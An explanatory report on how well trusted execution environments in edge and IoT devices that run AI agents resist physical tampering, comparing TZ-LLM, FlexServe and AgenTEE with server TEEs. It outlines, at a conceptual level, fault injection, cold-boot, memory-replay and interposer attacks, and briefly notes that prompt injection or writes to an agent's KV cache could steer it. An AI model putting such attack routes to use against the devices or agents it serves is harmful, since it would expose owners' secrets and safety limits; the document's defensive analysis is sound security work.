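# Physical tamper resistance of trusted execution environments on edge and IoT devices that run AI agents

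## What is a trusted execution environment, and what does it guard on a device that runs an AI agent?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor. The rest of the device's software, including the operating system, cannot read or change the code and data inside it. TEEs first appeared in mobile phones in the early 2000s, and Gunn, Asokan and colleagues expect nearly every smartphone and tablet to have one (*Hardware Platform Security for Mobile Devices*, 2022). On a phone, the TEE typically matches fingerprints and faces, guards banking credentials and decrypts copy-protected films.

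The same mechanism is now built into computers for robots, cameras, vehicles and industrial gateways. Some of these computers run AI agents, which are models combined with software that lets them keep context, plan steps and act through tools or motors. An edge device is a computer that runs its workload where the data arises, outside a data center, and small ones are called Internet of Things (IoT) devices. Many of these devices are placed where strangers can pick them up. A TEE's isolation protects against hostile software. Physical tamper resistance is how well that protection holds when someone tampers with the hardware itself.

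### What there is to protect

A delivery robot could be built around the Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. The developer kit has 128 GB of memory and a 130-watt power limit, and NVIDIA markets it for running generative AI models on board. A language model on this robot could read the camera feed and messages from the depot, choose the next step, and call tools that drive the wheels, open the parcel hatch and query the depot's server.

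The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually cost the most to produce. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying for it. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can also practise on the copy until some input reliably fools the model, then try that input on every other robot with the same or a similar model. Weights that anyone may download don't need to be kept secret, but they still need protection against change. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for running agents inside TEEs, cites research in which removing a single critical parameter ruined a model's output.

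Abdollahi and colleagues also list components that surround the model, including the system prompt and the agent's code. The system prompt is standing text that sets the agent's role, its safety constraints, the tools it may use and the conditions for using them. The code adds decision logic and memory management. Even a partial leak of this material makes it easier to write a prompt injection, which is text planted in the agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

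While the model runs, it stores intermediate attention results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for each new word. The cache encodes the meaning of what the model has read so far, including the system prompt. Someone who can read the cache may be able to reconstruct the prompt, and someone who can write to it may steer the agent without changing the visible prompt.

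The robot also holds credentials for its tools, such as the token it uses to access the depot's server. Other stored rules limit its actions, such as a top speed or a ban on opening the hatch away from the delivery address. These rules may not be secret, but they have to stay unaltered because the agent controls the robot's motors.

The robot's owner wants to protect the credentials, the rules and the camera images, while its maker wants to protect the weights and the prompt, and may count the owner among the people to keep out. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine learning model from attackers, potentially including its own customers. The document was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A customer who attacks the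 device has it lawfully and can take as long as the work needs.

### TrustZone

The vast majority of TEEs in mobile devices use TrustZone, a design from the chip company Arm. The robot also has TrustZone. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* documentation describes an open-source TEE that runs on it in the Jetson Thor and Orin series.

TrustZone splits a processor into two worlds. The normal world runs Linux, the drivers and most applications. The secure world, which is the TEE, runs a much smaller operating system with a few services, such as key management. According to Arm's *TrustZone for AArch64* (2020), a processor core is in one world at a time, and each access it makes to memory or a peripheral is marked with that world. Circuitry between the core and memory checks the mark against the region's security setting and blocks normal-world access to secure regions. Secure-world code can access both worlds,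 and only it can change how memory is divided between them. To switch worlds, a core must go through the secure monitor, firmware at the highest privilege level that saves one world's working state and restores the other's.

An attacker who takes over Linux on the robot can therefore read everything in the normal world but cannot see into the secure world. The attacker can still send requests to the secure world through memory that Linux can write to, so each secure service has to treat those requests as possibly hostile. Linux also often decides when the secure world runs, so an attacker can keep it waiting. Arm acknowledges that this arrangement protects confidentiality without guaranteeing availability. Losing availability matters more for a robot that keeps a safety check in the secure world than for a device that only uses it to play films. For such cases, the architecture has high-priority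 interrupts that the normal world cannot block.

Memory is the tighter constraint for AI. The secure world typically has a couple of hundred kilobytes of on-chip working memory, while a language model's weights take up gigabytes. Designers can also reserve part of the external memory chips, but Arm warns that an attacker can read or modify off-chip memory more easily. Abdollahi and colleagues consider TrustZone a poor fit for whole agents because it limits both memory and access for outside developers. Most designs for edge devices run only part of a model inside the TEE. Oesch and colleagues see the TEE as most useful for controlling access to the model. The device has to show that it is in an approved state before the TEE receives the model or the key that decrypts it.

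### Realms

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) supports larger workloads. It runs them in realms, which are hardware-isolated virtual machines. A virtual machine is a complete computer in software, with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one chip, can ordinarily read all of them, but it cannot read a realm.

CCA has four worlds (normal, secure, realm and root), while TrustZone has two. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains that monitor firmware in the root world keeps the other worlds apart with a table that assigns each small block of physical memory to one world. The hardware checks the table on every access. If the hypervisor maps a realm's private memory into its own address space, the access fails before any data leaves the memory system. The firmware can also reassign blocks while the device runs,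 so realms can be created and removed and can use whatever memory is free, whereas TrustZone's secure world is a single partition with fixed borders.

Arm describes the change as separating the management of resources from access to them. The normal-world host still decides whether a realm runs and how much memory it gets. A program called the Realm Management Monitor carries out the host's requests. Abdollahi and colleagues put it at about 27,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 300,000 for the hypervisor, which a realm's owner no longer has to trust. The Linux kernel documentation's *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* page describes an address space with two halves, one protected and one shared with the normal world for exchange with the outside.

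A realm's security does not depend on the secure world either. Slides for Arm by Vafeiadi Bila (2024) list both the secure world and the host software as untrusted by a realm. This suits an agent whose parts come from different companies. The model can run in one realm and the agent code in another, and neither supplier has to rely on the robot maker's secure services, though both still rely on the chip and its firmware.

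The robot's model would run mostly on a graphics processor (GPU). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, notes that realm isolation covers the main processor but does not natively extend to the memory of a separate GPU. An extension to CCA lets a realm check such a device's identity and state before giving it access to the realm's memory. Mordaunt wrote in July 2026 that developers were still adding Linux support for this extension.

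CCA hardware is also scarce. In April 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues found none on sale and tested their design with a prototype on a low-cost embedded board. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 server processor does include CCA functions, according to heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200*, and Microsoft opened a preview of virtual machines on that chip at its 2026 Build conference. The Jetson Thor's cores support CCA in principle, but the developer who posted *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU* on Arm's community forum had not found a way to switch it on. TrustZone is therefore the TEE to plan on for the delivery robot.

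### From power-on to a decrypted model

Isolation at run time gives little protection if someone can replace the TEE's software before it starts. The defence begins with the root of trust, the fixed code and keys in the chip that every later security check depends on. Secure boot builds on the root of trust by running each start-up stage only if its signature is valid. In remote attestation, a device uses a signed statement to prove to a remote party what hardware and software it runs.

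In the factory, the manufacturer writes two items into on-chip memory that nobody can rewrite, as Gunn and colleagues describe for a typical Arm device. One is a secret key unique to that chip, which only code in the TEE can use. The other is the public key that verifies the first software to run, or a hash of that key (a short fingerprint that changes if the key changes). The unique key ties data to a single robot, so a copy of its storage is unreadable on another. If all chips had the same key, breaking one would expose the data on all of them. The manufacturer can also blow fuses that permanently disable external debugging. In this example, the manufacturer stores the encrypted model on the robot and keeps the decryption key on its own server.

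When the owner switches the robot on, the start-up goes as follows.

1. The processor runs the boot ROM, a small program inside the chip that nobody can overwrite. No earlier code exists to check it, so everything afterwards depends on it being right.
2. The boot ROM loads the second-stage boot code from flash storage and verifies the manufacturer's signature on it. The device also compares the firmware version with a counter that can only go up, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old release with a known hole.
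3. The second stage sets up the external memory, then verifies and loads the software for the secure world and for the normal world.
4. Along the way, each stage takes a hash of the next one before starting it, and keeps the result where later code cannot alter it.
5. Once the network is up, the robot asks the manufacturer's server for the model key. The server answers with a nonce, an unpredictable number for this one exchange. Code in the TEE signs the hashes together with the nonce, using an attestation key.
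6. A verifier, which may be part of the same service, checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. The nonce shows that the signature is new and not a recording of an earlier answer.
7. If everything matches, the server releases the key and the TEE decrypts the model.

Secure boot runs its checks on the device alone, and the designer decides what happens when one fails. If the second boot stage fails its check, the device usually stops. If the Linux image fails, Arm suggests that a designer might let the device start but deny it the TEE's services, so the robot would power up but never get its model. With attestation, a remote party decides whether to accept the device, and can also refuse one that started correctly but runs outdated software.

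Oesch and colleagues call a measurement of this kind a snapshot. It can show the server that the stored model was correct, but not that a later computation used that model. The server can also trust the measurement only while the attestation key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. Birkholz and colleagues rank how well devices protect this key. At the low end, a Bluetooth speaker may have only its sturdy housing to isolate the key. A TEE counts as moderate protection. High protection requires specialized hardware that withstands opening of the chip package, disturbances of power and clock, and side channels, which leak information through power use, emissions or timing.

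The model's weights have to reach the memory and the GPU, and a TEE cannot protect them if it sends them unencrypted over wiring an attacker can tap. Memory encryption, on chips that have it, addresses part of this problem.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Engineers distinguish three ways a device can deal with physical intrusion. Tamper resistance makes intrusion hard, for instance with a hardened casing. Tamper evidence makes it visible afterwards, for instance with a seal that breaks when someone opens the lid. Tamper response means the device reacts to the intrusion, for instance by erasing its keys when a sensor detects it.

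A tamper seal helps only if somebody inspects it, which is plausible for a robot that returns to a depot every night but much less so for a camera on a pole. Automatic responses to tampering can also harm the device's owner. Some reprogrammable chips combine voltage and temperature sensors with automatic key erasure, and Oesch and colleagues caution that an attacker who deliberately triggers this response may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. A robot that erased its model key in the middle of a road would be a similar case.

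A TEE controls which software can reach which memory, and does not by definition include any of these measures. Some chips add physical protection around the TEE, and some devices keep their most valuable keys in a secure element, a small separate chip built to resist physical attack. Two examples from Gunn and colleagues show that the need for such protection depends on the attacker. A TEE is a reasonable way to protect banking credentials on a phone from malicious apps. A subsidy lock, which ties a cheap phone to one network operator, has to hold against the phone's own user, so the operator needs hardware that can withstand physical attack. A company that hides model weights from the buyer of its robot has the same need.

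### Four attackers

Oesch and colleagues describe four profiles of attackers on an edge AI device, roughly in order of the access each requires. The last column applies each profile to the delivery robot.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (A1) | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design | Hold up printed signs and watch how it drives |
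| Software control (A2) | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the TEE | Take over Linux through a flaw in a network service |
| Device capture (A3) | Hold the device, read its storage, use debug interfaces, measure power use or emissions, attempt limited fault injection | Steal it and put the circuit board on a bench |
| Laboratory access (A4) | Also open the chip package and probe the circuits inside | Take the processor to a chip-analysis laboratory |

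Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock, electromagnetic field or exposure to light so that it computes wrongly. It is also why the attacker profiles cannot be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest. Two published attacks, CLKSCREW on TrustZone and Plundervolt on Intel's SGX, caused faults from software, without physical access, by misusing the processor's power-management controls. Conversely, an attacker who holds the device may not control its software. A thief who steals a robot with sound secure boot and closed debug ports can measure its power use for weeks without running any code in the TEE. Testing a defence against device capture therefore does not show that it holds against a remote intruder, or vice versa.

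The profiles also don't specify how much effort an attacker makes. Oesch and colleagues want security claims to include the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment used, and the number of devices the attacker has captured. They treat theft of the manufacturer's signing keys and tampering in the supply chain as separate scenarios, since both can make malicious software look official.

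They judge that TEE isolation works against an attacker who controls the software and, depending on the platform, against some attacks by someone who has captured the device. Protecting against an attacker with laboratory access requires a separately justified physical protection boundary. They ask anyone who claims that a TEE withstands device capture to state which physical attacks were tested, mitigated or ruled out of scope.

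## Do TEE designs for on-device agents cover physical attack?

TEE designs for on-device agents mostly do not cover physical attack. Three systems from 2026 run a language model, or a whole agent, inside a TEE on an Arm device. Their designers all exclude physical attack from the threat model, which states what an attacker can do and what the system promises in response. Two of the three teams also name the device's own user, who can take the device apart, as a possible thief.

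### From part of the model to all of it

Earlier designs put only part of a model inside the TEE because the rest did not fit. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical TrustZone secure world has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to the AI accelerator. DarkneTZ therefore runs the last layers of a neural network in the secure world and the earlier ones outside, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. ShadowNet sends the heavy linear layers to the accelerator with their weights disguised and keeps the other layers inside. Each time computation moves between the two, the processor has to switch worlds and disguise or restore the data, which slows the model down.

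The disguise also turned out to be weak. Many private models are adapted from public ones, so a thief can start from the public version and has less to recover. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *TZ-LLM* that attacks using public models can defeat the disguising schemes, a finding they credit to the team behind a later design, TEESlice. With TEESlice, the developer instead trains the model so that only parameters with nothing private in them run outside the TEE. Wang and colleagues object that this requires modifying the model and still leaves part of it outside the TEE.

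Moving the whole model inside the TEE answers that objection but leaves the weights more exposed to physical attack, because once decrypted they fill gigabytes of memory in chips outside the processor. A small private part could, in principle, stay in memory on the processor, where it would be much harder for an attacker to reach.

### Three designs

TZ-LLM runs llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, as an application in TrustZone's secure world. TrustZone's memory controller can protect only eight contiguous regions of physical memory, and an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 GB. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for the phone's other apps. Reserving it on demand means clearing the space, reading the encrypted weights from flash storage and decrypting them. These steps, plus starting the software, added 11.6 seconds before the model could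 begin work.

Wang and colleagues hide most of the wait by overlapping these steps. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the secure world can compute with one layer while it loads and decrypts the next. They also let Linux and the secure world share the accelerator. Linux still handles scheduling and power management, and the secure world contains only the part of the driver that launches jobs, about 1,000 lines of code compared with an estimated 60,000 or more for the whole driver.

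The tests ran four models on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory. The design's time to first word was 76 to 91 percent shorter than that of a plain TrustZone version. Compared with an unprotected version that also loads its weights from flash, its time to first word was 5 to 28 percent longer and its text generation was 1 to 5 percent slower. An unprotected model that stays loaded in memory starts answering short chat prompts at least twice as fast as the protected design.

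*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a contiguous block of memory. A small monitor at the hypervisor's privilege level controls a page table that maps the addresses Linux uses to physical memory. To protect a page, the monitor removes it from this table and lets the secure world use it. Linux still controls how much memory it lends and can request its return. Before returning a page, FlexServe erases any weights on it, and encrypts and stores any cached context.

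On a NanoPC-T6 board with half its 16 GB of memory already in use, setting aside 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44. The first word of an answer came on average ten times sooner than with plain TrustZone, and 2.4 times sooner than with a version that already overlapped its loading steps and used the accelerator. In ten agent workflows, some of which chained several models, the average gains over these two baselines were 14-fold and 2.9-fold. Other programs kept 97 percent of their speed.

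FlexServe also signs each answer together with a hash of the request, so a remote machine can check that the answer came from the protected model. The signature does not help a Linux program on the same device, because an attacker who controls the kernel can change the answer after it leaves the secure world and rewrite the program to skip the check. On the delivery robot, that program could be the one that turns the model's answer into motor commands.

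AgenTEE, a design by Abdollahi and colleagues, protects more of the agent by running the agent's code, the model and the third-party apps in separate realms. Each realm starts from a public image that contains no secrets, then opens an encrypted connection to its owner and presents an attestation token. The owner sends the weights, the prompt or the credentials only after checking the token. The realms exchange data through shared memory that the hypervisor cannot read.

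Abdollahi and colleagues tested AgenTEE on OpenCCA, a prototype of the CCA architecture that runs on a Rock 5B board, because no CCA hardware was on sale. They ran a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small models. The largest end-to-end slowdown compared with ordinary Linux processes was 5.14 percent, for a chatbot query that took 98.25 seconds in AgenTEE instead of 93.45. With the larger model, which has about a billion parameters, a chatbot answer took nearly five minutes with or without protection, because the tests did not use an accelerator. The researchers acknowledge that the percentages are therefore a rough guide to the slowdown on real CCA chips.

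They also assume that users trust the normal world, which carries input to the agent. This is reasonable for someone typing on a phone, but less so for a robot whose camera frames pass through Linux, where malware could replace them with images of an empty road.

Designers also have to decide how finely to divide the agent. In *From Pixels To Agents*, a talk for Samsung Research, Ozkan and Jeong (2026) compared keeping the model and the agent's memory in one realm with giving each its own. One realm is simpler and faster, but an attacker who subverts the model through prompt injection can also reach the memory. With two realms, every exchange between the model and the memory has to cross a boundary, and they measured up to a tenfold overhead for messages sent naively. They ran their tests on an emulator, so these figures are also provisional.

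### What the designers exclude, and why

The table lists the threat models. It includes ASGARD, a system by Moon and colleagues that protects AI models on existing Arm chips with virtual machines and a small trusted hypervisor.

| System | Attacker it addresses | What has to be trustworthy | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Controls Linux, its apps and peripherals, and wants the weights or intermediate results | TrustZone hardware, the secure operating system, the model software, the accelerator | Physical attacks on memory confidentiality, side channels, denial of service |
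| FlexServe | Takes over the Linux kernel after start-up, and wants to read or alter the model, its input or its output | The secure world, the monitor, secure boot | Physical attacks, side channels, denial of service |
| AgenTEE | Controls the normal world or supplies another component, and wants someone else's secrets | CCA hardware and firmware | Physical attacks, side channels in the processor |
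| ASGARD | Controls the normal world, including its main hypervisor, and wants the model | The small hypervisor, the secure world | Physical tampering, for instance with the accelerator or its wiring |

Each design thus addresses an attacker with control of the software, and stops short of one who has captured the device.

Wang and colleagues give the most specific reason. TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption, so the decrypted weights are readable in the memory chips, and an attacker could recover them with a cold-boot attack, which reads what remains in memory after a reset or power loss. Wang and colleagues regard this as a limit of TrustZone's hardware that future hardware can remove, and cite Arm's CCA. Moon and colleagues likewise write that extra hardware support would allow a stronger threat model.

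FlexServe excludes physical attacks, "like most TEE systems". Wu and colleagues add that existing defences against them are a separate matter and can be applied on top. That works for a designer who is still choosing a chip, but it is little help to the owner of a finished device, because memory encryption can't be added to a processor made without it.

Abdollahi and colleagues give no separate reason for excluding physical attack. They assume that CCA's guarantees hold, and that assumption does not cover physical attack. Yet their abstract describes devices "potentially controlled by malicious users". The two statements are compatible only if those users attack solely through software. AgenTEE is designed to protect against a user who takes over the operating system, with no stated protection against soldering wires to the board.

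### Does the future hardware solve it?

TEE designs for on-device agents cover physical attack only in part. Arm's introduction to CCA (Arm, 2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, describes worlds that the hardware separates by blocking forbidden accesses and encrypting physical memory. Someone who reads the memory chips of such a device gets ciphertext. This protects against the simple cold-boot attack and would be a real improvement on TrustZone.

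The *Arm CCA Security Model 1.0* (Arm, 2021) specifies baseline memory protection for deployments where "physical attack on host hardware is deemed out of scope". The baseline requires separate encryption for each world, with ciphertext that depends on the memory address and changes at each boot. It does not require a check that the contents are unaltered or that they are the latest values written. Arm describes such checks as optional and says they reduce speed and use extra memory. A 2022 Arm slide also lists physical probing and replay of memory as threats that need additional hardware. A chip can therefore meet the 2021 baseline and still accept old data that an attacker has put back into its memory.

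Arm is stricter about the connection to a separate accelerator. If a realm uses a device on another chip, Arm requires the link between them to withstand physical attempts to read, alter or replay data. A model's weights could therefore be better protected on their way to the GPU than in main memory.

The firmware that separates the worlds is less exposed to memory probing than the agent. *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support* assumes that Trusted Firmware-A, the open-source reference firmware, runs entirely from on-chip memory, so probing external memory does not expose it. An agent's model is far too large to fit in on-chip memory. The document rates its new threats only for servers, though a later revision may cover other settings.

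CCA's baseline only makes memory unreadable, so it does not remove the threat of physical memory attacks. Ozkan and Jeong list these attacks among the weaknesses of on-device AI without confidential computing, which could suggest that confidential computing removes them.

CCA hardware has come later than Arm planned. When Arm released the first CCA specification in 2021, it expected production-ready chips in about two to three years, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture*. CCA has since reached servers with Microsoft's Cobalt 200. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces full production for Vera CPU shipping later this year* reports that NVIDIA also lists confidential computing as a feature of Vera, an Arm server processor due from NVIDIA's partners in the second half of 2026, but that label alone does not establish that Vera uses CCA.

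There is no comparable product for edge devices, since the Jetson Thor supports CCA only in principle. In July 2026, Mordaunt called the software work to support the architecture a massive undertaking that was still going on.

### What a TEE's promise rests on

These designs all rely on the same argument, that software outside the TEE cannot get in if the hardware behaves as its makers specify. The argument holds under that condition, and better software can strengthen the protection against outside software. Physical attacks target the condition itself, which contains four assumptions about the hardware. Researchers have broken each of them on commercial chips.

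TZ-LLM and FlexServe both rely on secure boot to verify the software they trust. If a fault makes the processor skip the signature comparison during boot, the processor can start a secure-world operating system that the attacker wrote, and that system could read out the model.

Remote attestation may not reveal the swap. For CCA, Arm recommends keeping the keys and the record of what started in a separate protected subsystem, out of reach of compromised firmware on the main processor. But Arm explains that this subsystem receives the main firmware's hash from the main processor's start-up code rather than computing it. If a fault corrupts that step, the subsystem can sign a false report.

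The device's keys have to stay secret. Someone who extracts the attestation key can put it on a laptop, answer the server's nonce and sign the hashes an unmodified robot would report. Arm says attestation is partly meant to assure that a workload runs on a real CCA platform and not a simulation, and a stolen key removes that assurance. In AgenTEE, the owners send their weights, prompts and credentials as soon as attestation succeeds, so the impostor would receive them all without breaking into a realm.

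TZ-LLM stores the model's key in flash, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. Anyone who obtains that second key can copy the storage and decrypt the model elsewhere. An attacker who obtains the key that signs FlexServe's answers could forge an answer that a remote machine would accept as coming from the protected model.

Memory has to be both private and current. If it isn't private, an attacker can read the weights, the system prompt and whatever the agent has just seen. If it isn't current, an attacker can undo updates. Suppose the robot's depot lowers its speed limit or cancels a credential, and the change is stored in memory. An attacker who recorded the earlier contents and can write them back can restore the old value. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the old ciphertext is still valid. Arm gives the examples of returning a realm to an earlier state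 and moving contents from one realm into another.

The tables that enforce isolation may be in the same memory. FlexServe keeps its monitor, including the page table that hides protected pages from Linux, in what TrustZone treats as normal memory. Linux cannot reach it while protection is on, and a hash check catches any change Linux made while protection was off. The design does not account for an attacker who alters the contents of the memory chips after that check. Such an attacker might expose the model to Linux by changing one entry in the page table.

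Finally, the processor has to compute correctly while the TEE is running. TZ-LLM's secure world verifies what it receives from Linux. It checks that new memory adjoins the memory it already holds, that model data match their checksums, and that accelerator jobs arrive in order. Each check ends in a comparison, and a fault at the right moment could make the processor accept a bad value. Arm requires CCA chips to let software choose only stable hardware settings. This blocks attackers who misuse the chip's own power controls, but not those who interfere with the power supply from outside.

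A fault can also change the result without breaking the isolation. If the model's arithmetic goes wrong inside the TEE, the robot may choose a different action even though nothing has leaked and no software has changed. FlexServe would still sign the wrong answer.

The assumptions also depend on one another. Code that gets past the boot check may be able to use the device's keys, and altered memory can make sound code act against the owner's interests. Attestation is a weak check on all of these assumptions because it mainly reports software and configuration. Attaching a wire to the memory bus does not change any hash, so a tampered device can send the server the same report as an intact one.

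### When the exclusion is reasonable

There is a good case for leaving physical attack out, because software attacks can reach many more devices. An attacker with a working flaw in Linux can use it over the network on every device that runs the same version, while a physical attacker has to get hold of each device and work on it. Wu and colleagues put the Linux kernel at 40 million lines of code and count 9,756 published vulnerabilities. Many developers have not blocked even easy attacks. Moon and colleagues cite research which found that a significant share of on-device models had no protection, and that attackers can often extract the others from memory while they run. A TEE that stops these attacks is worth having, even if someone with a laboratory could still break it.

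There is also a practical reason to leave physical attack out of scope. Physical resistance depends on the particular chip and board, so a team that designs isolation software cannot establish it for every product that may use the design. By stating their assumptions, these teams show manufacturers what the hardware has to provide. The same software may also be more secure on a chip that resists tampering better. Makers of server TEEs similarly limit the physical attacks they cover, though they can usually assume that the servers are in a locked building.

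The argument that physical attacks do not scale holds only for some targets. A physical attacker would have to open a thousand robots to steal camera images from all of them or take control of them. But every robot holds the same model weights, so the attacker needs to extract them only once and can then copy the file freely. The same is true of any key that the whole fleet shares. A physical attack on one device can also make the rest easier to attack, if the attacker uses it to read out secret firmware and finds a software flaw there.

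Excluding physical attacks is hardest to justify when the device's holder is the adversary. Wang and colleagues aim to prevent "the leakage of proprietary models to end users". They assume that such a user has full control of Linux, which is already a demanding test, but they also assume that a user determined enough to take over the operating system will leave the memory chips alone. Nothing about the user's position makes this likely, and the user can even buy a second device to practise on. Whether a physical attack is worthwhile depends on its cost and on the value of the model, and none of the three teams estimates either.

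The delivery robot's TEE therefore supports some promises and not others. The manufacturer can tell a customer that malware in Linux will not read the secrets inside the TEE, provided the design and its firmware are sound and nobody has tampered with the robot. This promise holds up well because the customer has no reason to attack the hardware. If a thief takes the robot, the promise no longer covers the secrets in that robot, and the customer needs a way to cancel its credentials. The manufacturer also hopes that no customer will ever copy the model, but that depends entirely on how well the chip and board resist physical attack, which the published evaluations of TZ-LLM, FlexServe and AgenTEE did not test.

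## How does a device in the field differ from a server in a data center?

The main difference is who holds the hardware. A cloud server sits in a building whose operator controls entry and usually has little to gain from the server's secrets. The person holding a device in the field may want the secrets stored on it.

The table compares typical cases. Enterprise premises are sites such as factories, hospitals and shops where a customer runs AI on its own machines.

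| | Cloud data center | Enterprise premises | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The cloud provider | The customer | The owner or user, or whoever picks it up |
| How long an attacker can have it undisturbed | Minutes for a visitor, longer for an insider | A night or a weekend for an employee, no limit for the customer | Minutes for a passer-by, no limit for a thief or the owner |
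| Who would notice | Guards, technicians and monitoring software | Local staff, if they look | Often nobody, until the device disappears or misbehaves |
| Whether it stays online | Almost always | Usually, but some sites run disconnected on purpose | On and off, and an attacker can cut the connection |
| How fast someone can replace or patch it | Minutes to move the work to another server, central patching | Days or weeks, when the customer's staff find time | Patches wait for a connection, and a replacement needs a visit |
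| Identical units to practice on | The same processor model, unless the provider designs its own | Usually the same machine, from a dealer | As many as the attacker can afford |

Guidance on edge AI from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which took effect in July 2026, says that devices often operate in public or uncontrolled places and that their operators may find it hard to patch or supervise them continuously. The Centre recommends that a device with an unreliable connection store its logs and send them later. The owner may then learn of an intrusion long after the intruder has left.

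### Why server TEEs need a guarded building

A cloud customer uses a TEE to keep data private from the company that runs the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The main products are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines much as CCA protects realms, and Intel's older SGX, which protects individual programs.

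*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main use of TEEs shifted from programs on PC hardware to virtual machines on server processors. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that this shift turned TEEs into a cloud-only technology and conveniently removed attackers with physical access from the threat model. Customers then had to trust the cloud provider not to attack its own machines.

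The makers do include some physical attacks in what they defend against. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), they cover passive attacks but not active ones. Memory encryption protects against someone who removes memory chips and reads them, but it is not meant to stop someone who attaches hardware to the connection between processor and memory while the server runs, which researchers have done for under $1,000.

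AMD and Intel restated this boundary in October 2025, after researchers read secrets from server memory with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and memory. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel kept its earlier position on such attacks in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025).

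Intel (2025) had set out that position the day before, in response to two earlier interposer attacks on SGX. It said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security vulnerability. It pointed customers to a stronger integrity mode on its recent server processors, which helps against one of the two attacks.

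Intel claims somewhat broader protection for TDX. Its TDX white paper lists defences against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including some in which the attacker modifies or moves the contents, but it excludes replay of old contents. A customer therefore has to check which product and which mode a server uses before relying on "memory encryption".

Intel leaves the remaining risk with the customer, who "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". That is reasonable advice for someone choosing between cloud providers, but the delivery robot's only physical protection is its own casing, chips and board.

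According to Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD is building physical protection into the silicon of its Versal Gen 2 chips. So the exclusion for SEV-SNP is a decision about one product and where AMD expects it to run, and does not mean that AMD considers physical protection impossible.

### What cloud operators add

Cloud operators fill the gap with custody, which means they control who can touch a server from its delivery to its disposal. *Mind the Gap*, a blog post by Flashbots, a firm that runs blockchain services in TEEs, gives the example of a company that rents servers from Google. The company signs a contract, relies on Google's operational security and can go to court if something goes wrong. Access control also applies to the provider's own staff. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign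 cloud* that Microsoft is letting partners in the EU oversee its engineers' access.

The provider could still attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a disinterested third party and assume that the provider will not attack, because the damage to its reputation and revenue would far outweigh any gain. This economic argument is fairly convincing for a large provider with thousands of customers, but much weaker for an unknown operator with a few rented racks. It fails for a robot owner who wants the model.

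A data center's physical security also protects a customer's workload only if the workload runs there. Remote attestation identifies the processor and the software but not their location, and Flashbots notes that an attestation from a garage looks the same as one from a large data center. Someone could advertise a service as running in a well-known cloud but run it at home on a machine with an interposer attached.

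Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection with a server. None stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

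Some providers already offer evidence of where a workload runs. Google, for instance, signs a certificate for each virtual machine's software security module, and the certificate includes the machine's identity and project. This evidence works only within one provider's system, so Intel has designed a more general method, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, as well as Flashbots, describe it as follows.

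1. The provider records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a second identifier, which a factory reset replaces.
3. The provider signs a statement that the server with this second identifier belongs to its fleet.
4. The server's attestation includes the identifier, and the customer checks that it matches the provider's statement.

A server in someone's garage fails the last step because no provider has vouched for it. When a provider sells or retires a server, it resets the identifier, so the provider's old statement no longer applies.

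The method depends on careful inventory. A dishonest operator could carry a registered server out of the building, and the server would still pass until the statement expired or the provider updated its records. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by Intel engineers, sets a default lifetime of five years for a statement but recommends shorter periods because it has no built-in way to revoke one early.

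Data Center Execution Assurance, the method that Rezabek and colleagues built on Google Cloud, requires two linked signatures. One comes from the TEE and the other from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that the cloud provider has certified and that records what software started. The TEE's report identifies the module that the TEE belongs to, so the method detects an attacker who combines a TEE at home with a module in the cloud. On rented physical servers, the method also checks the hypervisor, which POE does not do, but the provider has to give customers access to the module.

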